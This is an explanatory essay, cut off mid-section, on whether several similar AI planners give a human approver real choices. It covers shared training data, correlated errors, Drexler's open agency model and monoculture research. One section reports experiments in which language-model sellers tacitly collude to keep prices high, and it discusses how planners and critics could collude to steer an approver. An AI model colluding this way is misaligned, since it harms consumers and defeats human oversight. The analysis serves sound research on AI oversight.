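# Rival plans from similar AI systems: do several AI planners give an approver real alternatives?

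## Approvers, AI planners and what the planners have in common

Several artificial intelligence (AI) systems can each draft a plan for the same problem, and a person can then accept one of the plans or reject them all. The approver is the person or body that accepts or rejects plans but drafts none. A planner is an AI system that drafts a plan, and the menu is the set of plans the approver considers in one decision. City councils, boards and ministers have long chosen among plans that other people wrote. Now the drafters may be computer programs that learned from much the same text by much the same methods, in which case a menu of four plans may contain fewer than four distinct ideas.

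Simple versions are already on the market. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has a feature that sends one question to several leading models and has a further model point out where the answers agree and differ, according to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*. Thomson Reuters describes a product that puts a question to three models and treats agreement as a sign of confidence and disagreement as a reason to slow down. The members of a council can also be roles, as in Duke University's *Using an AI council to improve reasoning verification and decision making* (2026), where one system can play all of them, such as a skeptic, an implementation lead and a citation checker. The open agency proposal would apply the same split between drafting and deciding to the use of powerful AI in general.

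Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a good approver has to judge each decision as an expert would, foresee unintended results and keep track of a many-step plan. People who approve one request after another tend to stop paying close attention, and people who see a machine's decision before forming their own are more likely to go along with it. Comparing several plans is easier than finding what is missing from one, but comparison draws attention to the points on which the plans differ and does not reveal an omission they all share.

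In a hypothetical example, the council of a town on a river that floods cannot draft a flood plan, so it asks four AI systems for one plan each. The plans are a wall along the river, a higher wall, a wall built in phases, and a wall with pumps. None of the plans includes a buyout, which would pay the owners of the lowest houses to move and leave the land for the river to flood. A buyout might be a poor idea, because the owners might refuse or the money might run out, but the council will not consider it unless someone at the meeting thinks of it.

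### From web text to an answer

Planners of this kind are language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the usual order. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text. Then, in pre-training, they have the model predict this text token by token and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which has learned a good deal of geography, engineering and prose style but is not yet an assistant. If asked for a flood plan, it might continue with a second request or a newspaper story about the council meeting.

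Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it example answers to imitate, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Few leading developers publish the details. One exception is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented a family of six models. The largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The team next used rewards to train five specialist versions, one of them for "knowledge work", merged them into a single model, and finally trained that model on example answers.

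The finished model gives only probabilities. To get an answer, software uses sampling: it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two settings mostly control this process. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a total probability of p. Suppose that after "The town should build a" a model gives "wall" 0.6, "levee" 0.3 and "reservoir" 0.1. At temperature 0.5 these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, the settings used in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a large study of how similar models' answers are, "reservoir" is excluded.

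One model can therefore write many different plans for the same request, but it draws them all from one distribution. If training has made buyouts very unlikely, asking again will seldom produce one. A higher temperature flattens the distribution but tends to make the text incoherent. An approver who asks four different systems hopes that each has a different distribution.

### What two planners can share

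How different the distributions are depends partly on the models' training data, which can include the same web text. Most language models learn from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of more than 300 billion web pages (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). It supplies 85.3% of Dolma, an openly published training set (Barolo, *From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Developers filter the archive in their own ways, but different filters can let the same pages through. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) reports that two collections built by independent teams shared 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish alone. Overlap on this scale is common but not inevitable. *Common Corpus* (2025), which presents a collection of openly licensed text, reports less than 2% page overlap with the thousand largest domains in a popular web collection.

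Two planners may also have the same base model under different names. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if it takes over the other's weights before further training or adaptation, but not if it only borrows the design or code. Many developers build on another model's weights, because some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. Among the open models tracked in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Qwen, the family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 1% of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. These figures are based on the number of published models, not on how much people use them, and the largest companies train their own base models. Still, a council that hired four small vendors could end up with four versions of Qwen.

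Planners with separate base models can still have learned from the same teacher model. Developers now train models on large amounts of synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, and much of that text came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The example answers used at the end of its training came mainly from two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that synthetic text, which several open models helped to write, makes up about 80% of the 1.15 trillion tokens in the middle stage of that model's training.

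GPT-OSS-120B wrote the part of the K2-Horizon data that shows planning, with risks and mitigations, timelines and fixed budgets. To vary these texts, the team crossed many genres with millions of questions and grounded each text in retrieved web documents. A teacher model's habits can still get into such data. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote programming exercises for the same project, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", and the team deleted the phrase. A habit of treating every flood as a construction problem, if a teacher model had one, would be much harder to notice than a repeated sign-off.

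Rating methods are another possible link, and probably an important one for plans, because no program can check whether a flood plan is good. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for post-training, ends with training on human preferences to shape the quality of open-ended answers that have no firm check. Developers often buy these judgements from the same few firms. Mercor, an American company that hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to assess models' answers, has OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its main customers, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese news report. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. This is weak evidence of shared taste, because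 developers with the same supplier may still use different raters or instructions. Some raters are language models. The K2-Horizon team used one as the judge for part of its training, and two developers who chose the same judge would be training towards the same preferences.

Finally, the planners share the prompt, which the approver can partly control. "How do we keep the river out?" strongly steers planners toward a wall, while "How do we reduce the harm that floods do here?" leaves room for a buyout. The council can't learn anything about the planners from similarities that the request forces. Homogeneity across models is the similarity beyond this that remains when different models get the same request.

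A council can rarely check most of this list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how most advanced models were developed. Even a known common ingredient would not by itself prove that the plans must be similar. Experiments are needed to find out how much each stage contributes to the similarity.

### Four ways in which plans can differ

The plans the council compares can differ in several ways. Some differ only in wording. For example, one planner may write a crisp memo with bullet points and another a long, cautious essay, but both recommend the same wall. The wording may affect which plan the council likes, but it doesn't give the council another option.

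A difference in means is worth more. The wall with pumps deals with rain that collects behind the wall, and the phased wall spreads the cost over years. These are real alternatives, and a town short of money might care a great deal about phasing. But both are ways of keeping water away from houses.

A plan's framing is how it defines the problem: its goal, its limits and what it treats as fixed. All four plans in the example leave the houses where they are and try to move the water. A buyout does the reverse. Changing a wall's height, schedule or equipment cannot produce a buyout, so a council that only improves the plans it has been given stays inside their framing. A blind spot is a possibility or danger that a planner regularly leaves out. One missing buyout could be chance, or even good judgement about this particular river, but a planner that leaves buyouts out for town after town, including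 towns where they would suit, has a blind spot.

Plans can also differ in their errors, which protects the approver. Suppose each planner underestimates the river's peak in one case out of five. If the errors were independent, all four planners would make the mistake together in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016 of cases, or one in 625, and in nearly every other case the council would get a warning from at least one plan. If all four got the peak from the same outdated web page, they would all be wrong together in one case out of five. Errors are correlated when two models make them together more often than they would if the errors were independent. Even plans that look quite different can have correlated errors, because a plan for a wall and a plan for a buyout can rely on the same wrong flood map.

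Researchers who compare thousands of answers cannot read them all, and many rely on embedding similarity. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The method grew out of work on single words, where, as Barolo explains, words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The similarity of two texts with lists a and b is usually the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A score means little without a baseline, the similarity expected if nothing unusual is going on. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that on one widely used embedding model, answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11, but answers to the same prompt that express different ideas score about 0.70 to 0.72.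 *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), using the same embedding model, reports an average of 0.657 for two people answering one prompt and 0.857 for one model answering twice. The score also combines kinds of similarity that a reader would judge separately. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show two answers that score 0.852 on another embedding model, although human readers gave the pair three out of five for similarity of meaning and one out of five for similarity of form. A wall plan and a buyout plan for the same town would both mention the river, the low houses and the budget, so they might well score high while disagreeing about what the problem is.

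### Likeness without contact

A council that receives four plans for a wall might wonder whether the planners had colluded. Collusion ordinarily means secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense. For AI systems, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) widens the term to any unwanted cooperation between them. Under the definition in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), agents that do not communicate, explicitly or implicitly, may be coordinating or cooperating but are not colluding.

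Models can make correlated choices without communicating or intending to. Two pupils who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistake in separate rooms, and two models trained on the same text can do likewise. The boundary between correlation and coordination is not perfectly sharp. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses agents that know they resemble one another, so each can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, and act on that without sending a message. Correlation is enough to explain the four walls without this kind of reasoning.

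Collusion and correlation need different remedies. A council that fears collusion can run the planners on separate machines, block messages between them and keep each from seeing the others' drafts. Those precautions don't reduce correlation, because whatever made the planners alike did so before the council sent its request. If the planners were correlated but not colluding, a search for secret messages would find none, and the council might mistake that for proof of independence.

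The fact that all four plans propose a wall doesn't show that anything has gone wrong either. Four competent engineers who had never met might all propose a wall if the site needs one. The council's four plans differ in height, schedule and equipment, but all leave the houses where they are. The council may accept one of them or none, which leaves open the question of how many choices the town has.

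## The view that several AI planners give an approver real choice

Some writers think the town has plenty of choices, or could have. They argue that an approver can get good plans even from planners nobody trusts, as long as several compete and they differ enough from one another. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, has developed the fullest version of this view.

### A menu in place of an agent

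Much early writing on AI risk imagined one powerful agent that has a goal, plans in private and acts, while humans try to keep control of it. In 2023, Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposed splitting that job into separate roles. Humans supply the goal as a prompt, and generative models (models that produce text or other material on request) write many different plans. Other AI systems critique and compare the plans to help humans choose one. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps with fixed budgets and schedules, while further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. A town council working this way might ask for forty flood plans, have the AI critics narrow them to four, choose one of those itself, and release money only for the first stage.

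Most of the plans are discarded, which is part of the safety case, because a bad plan has no effect unless someone adopts it. Planners also have to write their plans in a form that other systems can follow, so people can usually read them too, and Drexler notes that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The scheme does not require weak planners, since a model of any ability can fill any of the roles. The scheme suits large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, where people already separate planning from approval and auditing.

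The idea of a menu goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report that predates the current generation of AI assistants. Drexler argued that a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, so leaders would gain little by handing over the decision. Strategy seldom moves too fast for a human to decide each step, though missile defence may. Even in a hurry, a leader could choose from "a menu of presumably excellent options" on gut feeling.

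The 2019 report also gives a reason to want several plans when no single plan is best. People's aims conflict, and they often can't say in advance how much of one they would trade for another. Drexler therefore wants advisers to offer options that differ in cost, benefit and risk, and to drop an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one (the Pareto criterion). A cheap wall that leaves some risk and an expensive buyout that removes it would both remain. The council could then choose between them without having to explain to a machine how much it values money, safety and old neighbourhoods.

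### Why the planners have to differ

In the open agency model the plans are diverse, and so are the critics, the agents that do the work and the systems that monitor it. The model's safety claim depends on this diversity. If the council used copies of one model in every role, the critic would probably share the planner's mistakes, and the council would be trusting a single system after all. That would leave little to justify the title of Drexler's later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

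Drexler also argues that diversity makes collusion harder. If several planners and critics wanted to steer the council towards a plan that served their own aim, every critic would have to keep quiet about the plan's flaw, because one honest report could spoil the scheme. In the 2019 report, Drexler lists conditions that make this kind of cooperation easier: few participants, similar histories and objectives, repeated dealings, the ability to see what the others do, and a scheme that can survive a few defectors. The opposite conditions make it harder. Drexler thinks developers will often choose those for practical reasons, since different proposers and critics improve the answers, and a fixed model with no memory of earlier problems treats each decision as a one-off. The later restatement adds limits on communication to the conditions that hinder collusion.

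The usual objection is that systems much cleverer than their overseers would find ways to cooperate that the overseers had not foreseen. Experiments on present models can't settle this objection, but they can test whether collusion gets harder as systems become less alike. Economists study this with pricing games, in which AI sellers repeatedly set prices without communicating. The sellers are colluding tacitly if they still keep prices above the competitive level.

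The results give the argument partial support. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two patient sellers run by language models held prices 22% above the competitive level. This gap fell to 10% when one seller cared mainly about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Replacing one language model with a simple trial-and-error learning program reduced it to between 2% and 8%. A difference in model size alone had little effect. The gap was still 21% when a model with 32 billion weights competed with one with 14 billion, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. The gap rose to 36% with three sellers, then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

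Buying from different companies is a less reliable remedy. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers using cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and scored collusion from 0 (competitive profits) to 1 (monopoly profits). Markets in which all four sellers used the same model averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Google's and Anthropic's models together scored 0.92, higher than either did alone. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive, at 0.02, and part of that effect may come from OpenAI's model, which kept most of the markets it joined from settling on a price. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

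These games are a harsh test of Drexler's view, because the sellers meet every round and see each other's prices, conditions that he says favour collusion. A council that asks once for separate drafts is in a better position. Still, the experiments suggest that it should look for planners with different information, objectives and methods, and give little weight to which vendors supply them.

Diversity is the only safeguard on Drexler's list that works against both collusion and omissions that planners and critics share without colluding. His other safeguards do little about such omissions.

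### Searching as a group

Apart from safety, diversity may also produce better plans. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that major discoveries will come from diverse teams of AI agents rather than one superintelligent system. They expect such teams to search more widely, pursue unpopular ideas for longer, and let some members be bold while others are careful. They cite research on peptic ulcers as an example. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid, partly because an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right.

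Diversity causes friction in human teams and slows their coordination. Singer and Garzino Demo think that in AI teams it would mostly require more computing time, which is a smaller drawback. They don't think prompting a model to criticise its own work is enough to make a team diverse. They say it is useful, but if the model's training data has a gap, the critic it plays will generally have the same gap. They expect errors to be less correlated between models with different data and designs, which researchers can measure.

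Their case draws on formal work about groups of human researchers. Weisberg and Muldoon studied how a community explores more possibilities when its members take different approaches. Zollman showed that a tightly connected group can settle on its early results before it has properly tested a rival idea. The best-known result is Hong and Page's 2004 theorem, often summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

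The theorem treats a problem solver as a rule that takes one solution and returns another. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates this with a small example that has four possible plans, a to d, and three solvers.

| Plan | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
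| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If each starting plan is equally likely, solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 3/4 against 11/16 for each of the others. But when solver 1 starts from a, it gets no further than b, and a thousand copies of it would stop there too. The three solvers do better by taking turns. Solver 1 moves from a to b, solver 2 from b to c, and solver 1 from c to d. Even the two weaker solvers together average 13/16, which is better than solver 1 alone.

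The theorem needs strong assumptions, all of which Romaniega sets out. Every solver must value the plans in the same way, never make a plan worse, and keep the best plan on reaching it. For every plan short of the best, at least one solver must be able to improve it. The group's success follows almost immediately from these assumptions, which is why the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the theorem trivial. Thompson also found that the original statement was false because it did not rule out ties. Two solvers can switch back and forth between two equally good plans and never reach the best one.

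The assumption that should worry an approver is that someone can always improve the plan. Without solver 1, the other two can never get from c to d, however many copies of them the approver uses. If d is the buyout, they share a blind spot. The theorem assumes a group has no such blind spot, so it can't be evidence that a particular group of planners has none.

The comparison with copies also overstates the value of diversity. In the theorem, a second copy of a solver adds nothing, but a language model can produce a different plan when asked again. Romaniega replaces several of the assumptions, including the one about copies, with ones he considers more realistic and gets the opposite result, that ability matters more than diversity.

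The theorem is also hard to apply to a menu because the solvers in the example succeed by each working on what the last one produced. If the council gave plan a to all three separately, it would get back b, a and b, and the best plan on its menu would be worth 1/2. The theorem therefore supports letting planners revise one another's drafts more than collecting separate drafts and choosing among them. Zollman's result likewise concerns groups that learn from evidence over time.

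### What the best of several plans is worth

The gain from choosing among separate drafts can be calculated more directly. Let m be the average quality of a plan and s the spread (the standard deviation) around that average. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the qualities of any two plans on the menu have correlation r. The quality of plan i can then be split into a part that all the plans share and a part of its own:

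Qᵢ = m + s(√r · Z + √(1 − r) · Eᵢ)

Here Z and each Eᵢ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Z stands for whatever raises or lowers all the plans together, such as a flood map that every planner used. Choosing among the plans can't change Z, and Z averages zero. The approver gains only from picking the plan with the largest Eᵢ. If c(n) is the average size of the largest of n such draws, the expected gain over taking a single plan is

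gain = s × √(1 − r) × c(n)

The value of c(n) rises slowly, from 0.56 for two plans to 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The table gives the gain as a multiple of s.

| Number of plans | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |

Suppose that s is $10 million of flood damage avoided. Three independent planners would gain the town an expected $8.5 million over a single plan. Sixteen planners with a correlation of 0.8 would gain it $7.9 million, and the town would need twenty-two of them to do better than with the three independent planners. This partly supports the view, because even closely correlated planners improve the expected result, and an extra draft costs very little. But the council usually gains more by finding a planner that differs from the rest than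 by adding another similar one. It could even accept somewhat worse planners to get that independence. Four independent planners would match four with a correlation of 0.8 even if the independent planners' plans were on average 0.57s, or $5.7 million, worse.

The r in the formula is the correlation between the plans' qualities, not the similarity of their texts. The bell curve is a simplification that makes outstanding plans very rare, so it would understate the value of a planner that usually does no better than the others but occasionally produces a far better plan.

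The formula also holds only if the approver can recognise the best plan, and a body that can't draft plans may not be good at judging them. An approver who picks at random gains nothing from having more plans. Suppose instead that the approver's estimate of each plan is off by a random error with spread t. The gain becomes s²(1 − r)c(n) / √(s²(1 − r) + t²). If t is as large as s, four independent plans bring a gain of 0.73s, but four plans with a correlation of 0.8 bring only 0.19s. Poor judgement removes a larger share of the gain when the plans are alike, because errors more easily hide the small differences between them.

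Errors of judgement may not be random if planners learn to write what approvers like. As a partial answer, Drexler's 2019 report proposes training advisers on how well a plan would turn out if the client adopted it. The chance that the client will adopt the plan doesn't affect that measure, so this training gives an adviser no reason to oversell. Drexler concedes that the market may push the other way, since developers who compete for customers can profit from advice that is appealing but bad. More plans could then make things worse by giving the council more chances to fall for a persuasive one.

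### How much a choice conveys

A reader who replied to Drexler's post doubted that choosing among proposals contributes much to the plan adopted. A plan for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of information. No approver could read more than about four billion such plans, and a choice among four billion conveys only 32 bits, or four bytes, because 2³² is about 4.3 billion. A council that picks one of four plans conveys two bits, or at most 2.3 if it may also reject them all, so nearly all the information in the plan it adopts comes from elsewhere.

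As a remedy, the same reader suggested asking for two proposals at a time, reporting which is better, and letting the planner use the answer for the next pair. Four billion proposals would then yield two billion comparisons and up to two billion bits. For a council, one choice among forty plans conveys at most 5.3 bits, but comparing forty plans in twenty successive pairs conveys up to 20 bits, as much as a single choice among about a million plans.

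The objection's arithmetic is right, but it weakens Drexler's proposal less than it seems to. Bits measure how much the planners could learn about what the council wants, not how much the council gains. With four independent plans and good judgement, two bits are enough for a gain of slightly more than s. The council also conveys a good deal in the prompt, before it sees any plans.

Repeated feedback is still better than a single choice, and it fits a scheme in which people revise plans as they go. How much it helps depends on which plans the planners put in each pair. A council could compare twenty pairs of walls and settle on a height, schedule and type of pump it likes without ever being shown a buyout plan.

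## The view that the choice is narrower than it looks

A council that compares forty walls makes many choices, but none of them is about whether to move the houses. On a more sceptical view of AI planners, this is what an approver should normally expect, even if every planner is honest and able. The argument has four premises:

1. The planners learned from much of the same material.
2. Planners that learned from the same material tend to frame problems the same way and leave out the same possibilities.
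3. The approver can choose only from the plans on the menu.
4. The approver treats agreement among the planners as independent confirmation.

The first three claims are enough to show that the approver has fewer real alternatives than the number of plans suggests. The claim about agreement concerns a further harm. If a council treats four plans for a wall as four separate votes for a wall, it misses the buyout and becomes more confident that it has missed nothing, so it stops looking for other options.

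The first premise is easy to accept in general terms because the planners overlap in web text, base models, synthetic data and raters. But the argument works only if they share whatever shapes their plans. Two planners could have nearly all their web text in common and still differ because their developers rewarded different habits in post-training. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that shared training leads to shared framings and omissions. The theory behind that claim is older than today's AI assistants.

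### Monoculture in hiring

Farmers who sow a single variety, a monoculture, can lose the whole crop to one disease. Computer security researchers have compared networks in which every machine runs the same software to such crops. In both cases, monoculture causes harm when something unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can also make decisions worse in ordinary conditions.

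In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The candidates differ in value, but neither firm can observe the values, so each relies on an imperfect ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first hires the top person on its list, and the second hires the highest person on its own list who is still available. Each firm can get its ranking from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm that both firms can use. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking, mistakes included, while the two evaluators make their mistakes independently.

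Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator, and the first firm has used it. If the second firm also uses the algorithm, it gets the algorithm's second choice. If it uses its own evaluator, it gets the evaluator's first choice, unless the first firm has already hired that person. The two methods therefore differ only when the rankings put different people at the top, and the second firm then chooses between the evaluator's first choice and the algorithm's second. Under many models of error, the first choice is better on average, so the second firm should use its own evaluator. By the same reasoning, a committee that has hired its favourite and has another post to fill should meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh.

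Now let the algorithm improve. At some level of accuracy, the better ranking exactly makes up for the lost independence, and a firm whose rival uses the algorithm no longer cares which method it uses itself. Write U_A and U_H for the average value of the person a firm hires when it goes first with the algorithm or with its evaluator. For a firm that goes second, write two letters, the rival's method and then its own, so that U_AH is the value of hiring with an evaluator after a rival has used the algorithm. At the point of indifference,

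U_A + U_AA = U_H + U_AH

The left side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used evaluators, the total would be U_H + U_HH. A less accurate rival leaves good candidates behind more often, which helps the firm that goes second, so U_HH is larger than U_AH. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than at the point of indifference, even though each firm then gains by using it whatever the other does.

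In a small example of the trap, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. Each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.239 | 2.282 |
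| Firm uses its own evaluator | 2.227 | 2.241 |

In either column, the firm does better with the algorithm. But if both firms use it, they average 2.239, slightly less than the 2.241 they would average with their own evaluators.

The loss from sharing a ranking is small in two of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. It is about 4% in one, and in the other, with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Their result also depends on what kind of errors the rankings contain. Under one standard model, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with fifteen candidates, the second firm does better using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning*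 (2026), Peng and Garg found that monoculture can help applicants find a suitable match in some markets, although it makes outcomes more variable for people at high risk.

The model is about firms competing for staff, so it fits a council only loosely. The nearest equivalent is to treat every possible flood plan as a candidate and each planner as an evaluator that proposes its top-ranked plan. Sharing a ranking would do more harm here than in hiring, because the second firm has to hire someone different, while four planners can all propose the same wall. If the buyout were near the bottom of the shared ranking, the council would probably never see it. Kleinberg and Raghavan end with a similar warning that decision-makers with highly correlated evaluations miss "hidden gems", and that the damage may be hard to notice because it causes no sudden failure.

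The theorem assumes that everyone who uses the algorithm gets the same ranking. It explains why similarity between planners would matter, but in practice the planners an approver chooses between are usually different systems, and experiments have to measure how similar they are.

### Shared parts and shared failures

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea of monoculture to systems that are only built in similar ways. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common parts, such as training data or a base model, will fail the same people more often. To test it, they divided the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For example, if two lenders' models each misjudge 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will misjudge 1% of applicants. If both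 actually misjudge 3% of applicants, the ratio is 3.

The clearest support came from simple prediction programs trained on public records, including 1,000 German credit contracts and an American census survey of 3.6 million people. The programs learned either from one shared sample of people or from separate samples of the same size, drawn from the same records. Those that shared a sample were generally, but not always, more likely to fail the same people. Individual error rates were almost identical either way, so a buyer who tested the programs one at a time would not have noticed the overlap. A council that judges each plan separately has a similar problem, because the quality of one plan does not show what all four leave out.

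Sharing a base model had less regular effects. For images, Bommasani and colleagues compared programs built on CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of pictures and captions, with programs trained from scratch on a much smaller set of celebrity photographs. The programs trained from scratch had more failures in common, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They tentatively suggest that those programs all picked up the quirks of one small dataset, while CLIP's broad training gave the others some protection. For text, they adapted a single base model in three ways. The programs shared the most failures when only a final layer was trained on top of the unchanged base model. Yet a method that left 99.92% of the base model's weights unchanged produced about as many shared failures as one that adjusted them all. The researchers call sharing an "incomplete explanation"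 of why outcomes are alike.

These results support the direction of the effect in the second premise, but not its size. They suggest that later training can matter a great deal. A small, narrow ingredient, such as one teacher model's example plans, may make planners more alike than a vast archive of web pages does, although the experiments didn't test that. The experiments also counted wrong answers where the possible answers were fixed in advance, and a plan that omits a buyout isn't wrong in that sense. The sceptical view therefore needs evidence about open-ended answers as well as errors. Researchers have since measured both in language models.

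*Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, applies the idea to groups of AI agents under the name "monoculture collapse". The term includes agents that run on different models, if developers trained those models on similar data with similar methods. The explainer warns that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration". A single unusual case can mislead every agent at once, and the approver sees several confident systems agreeing, just as they would if everything had worked.

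The Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimity on a novel or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign, and adding checks of a different kind, such as human review or fixed rules. The council would still have to decide whether its question about the river is novel or ambiguous. The institute acknowledges that monoculture collapse was largely theoretical when it first described the problem in 2025, and it now cites measurements of correlated errors as early confirmation.

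### Options that never reach the menu

The premise that an approver can choose only from the plans it is given is not true by definition, because a council can also reject every plan, ask for more or amend one. The premise holds only if the council has no practical way to get an option that none of its members already has in mind.

Governments met this problem long before AI. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, described it in a memoir passage printed in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*. He thought cabinet departments were set up to produce one preferred policy, not a range of choices. A typical department told to present options would put its favourite between two absurd alternatives, so a president who knew nothing about the subject could satisfy his departments "by blindly choosing Option Two of any three choices".

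The power to say no did not help much either. Kissinger warned that a president who defers too readily to his officials' consensus ends up with a single course to approve or reject, and has nothing else ready to carry out if he rejects it. The river town would likewise have no flood plan if it rejected the four proposed walls.

Because Kissinger's departments narrowed the choice on purpose, a president had some ways to counter them. He could find out who wrote the paper and what they wanted, or ask a rival department with different interests. He could also detect the trick from the paper itself, since two foolish options beside one sensible option look suspicious to anyone who has seen the pattern before.

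AI planners can narrow an approver's options without anyone intending it. The approver can't question anyone about the missing buyout, because nobody decided to leave it out. No feeble alternative raises suspicion either, because all four plans for a wall are serious. On paper, an option the planners never thought of looks the same as one they considered and sensibly dropped. If a department were biased, the natural remedy would be to ask another planner, but a fifth AI planner may just propose a wall too.

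An alert approver might try to reason from what is missing, but experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) suggest that many people would not. Participants had to form beliefs from selectively presented information. Some corrected fully for what was missing, but many answered exactly as if the missing information did not exist. The council has a harder task than the participants did, because it doesn't know what rule, if any, determined which plans it would see.

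### Counting one source several times

The more independent the planners are, the more weight their agreement deserves. Suppose a wall and a buyout are equally likely to be the better choice for the town, and each planner picks the better one 80% of the time. One recommendation for a wall makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour. Four independent recommendations make them 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1. If all four planners followed the same source, their agreement counts no more than a single recommendation, and the odds are still 4 to 1.

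The council will seldom know which case it is in. If c is the chance that all four planners followed one source, the odds in favour of the wall are

(0.8c + 0.8⁴(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.2⁴(1 − c))

The odds drop from 256 to 1 to about 21 to 1 when c is one in ten, and to 6 to 1 when c is one half. So even a modest suspicion of a common source should remove most of the extra confidence that agreement brings. The fourth premise is that people don't make this correction.

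In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, the economists Enke and Zimmermann tested how well people correct for overlapping information under favourable conditions. Four computers each drew a noisy estimate of a hidden number, and participants had to estimate the number from four messages. One group saw all four computers' estimates. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each combining that estimate with one of the others. These participants could recover the other estimates by doubling each average and subtracting the first computer's estimate.

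In one round the hidden number was −23 and the computers drew 810, −822, −99 and 409, which average 74.5. People who saw those figures gave a median answer of 75. The other group saw 810, −6, 355.5 and 609.5, so every message included the first computer's large error. Averaging these four at face value gives 442.25. That group's median answer was 208.5, well above the correct average of 74.5.

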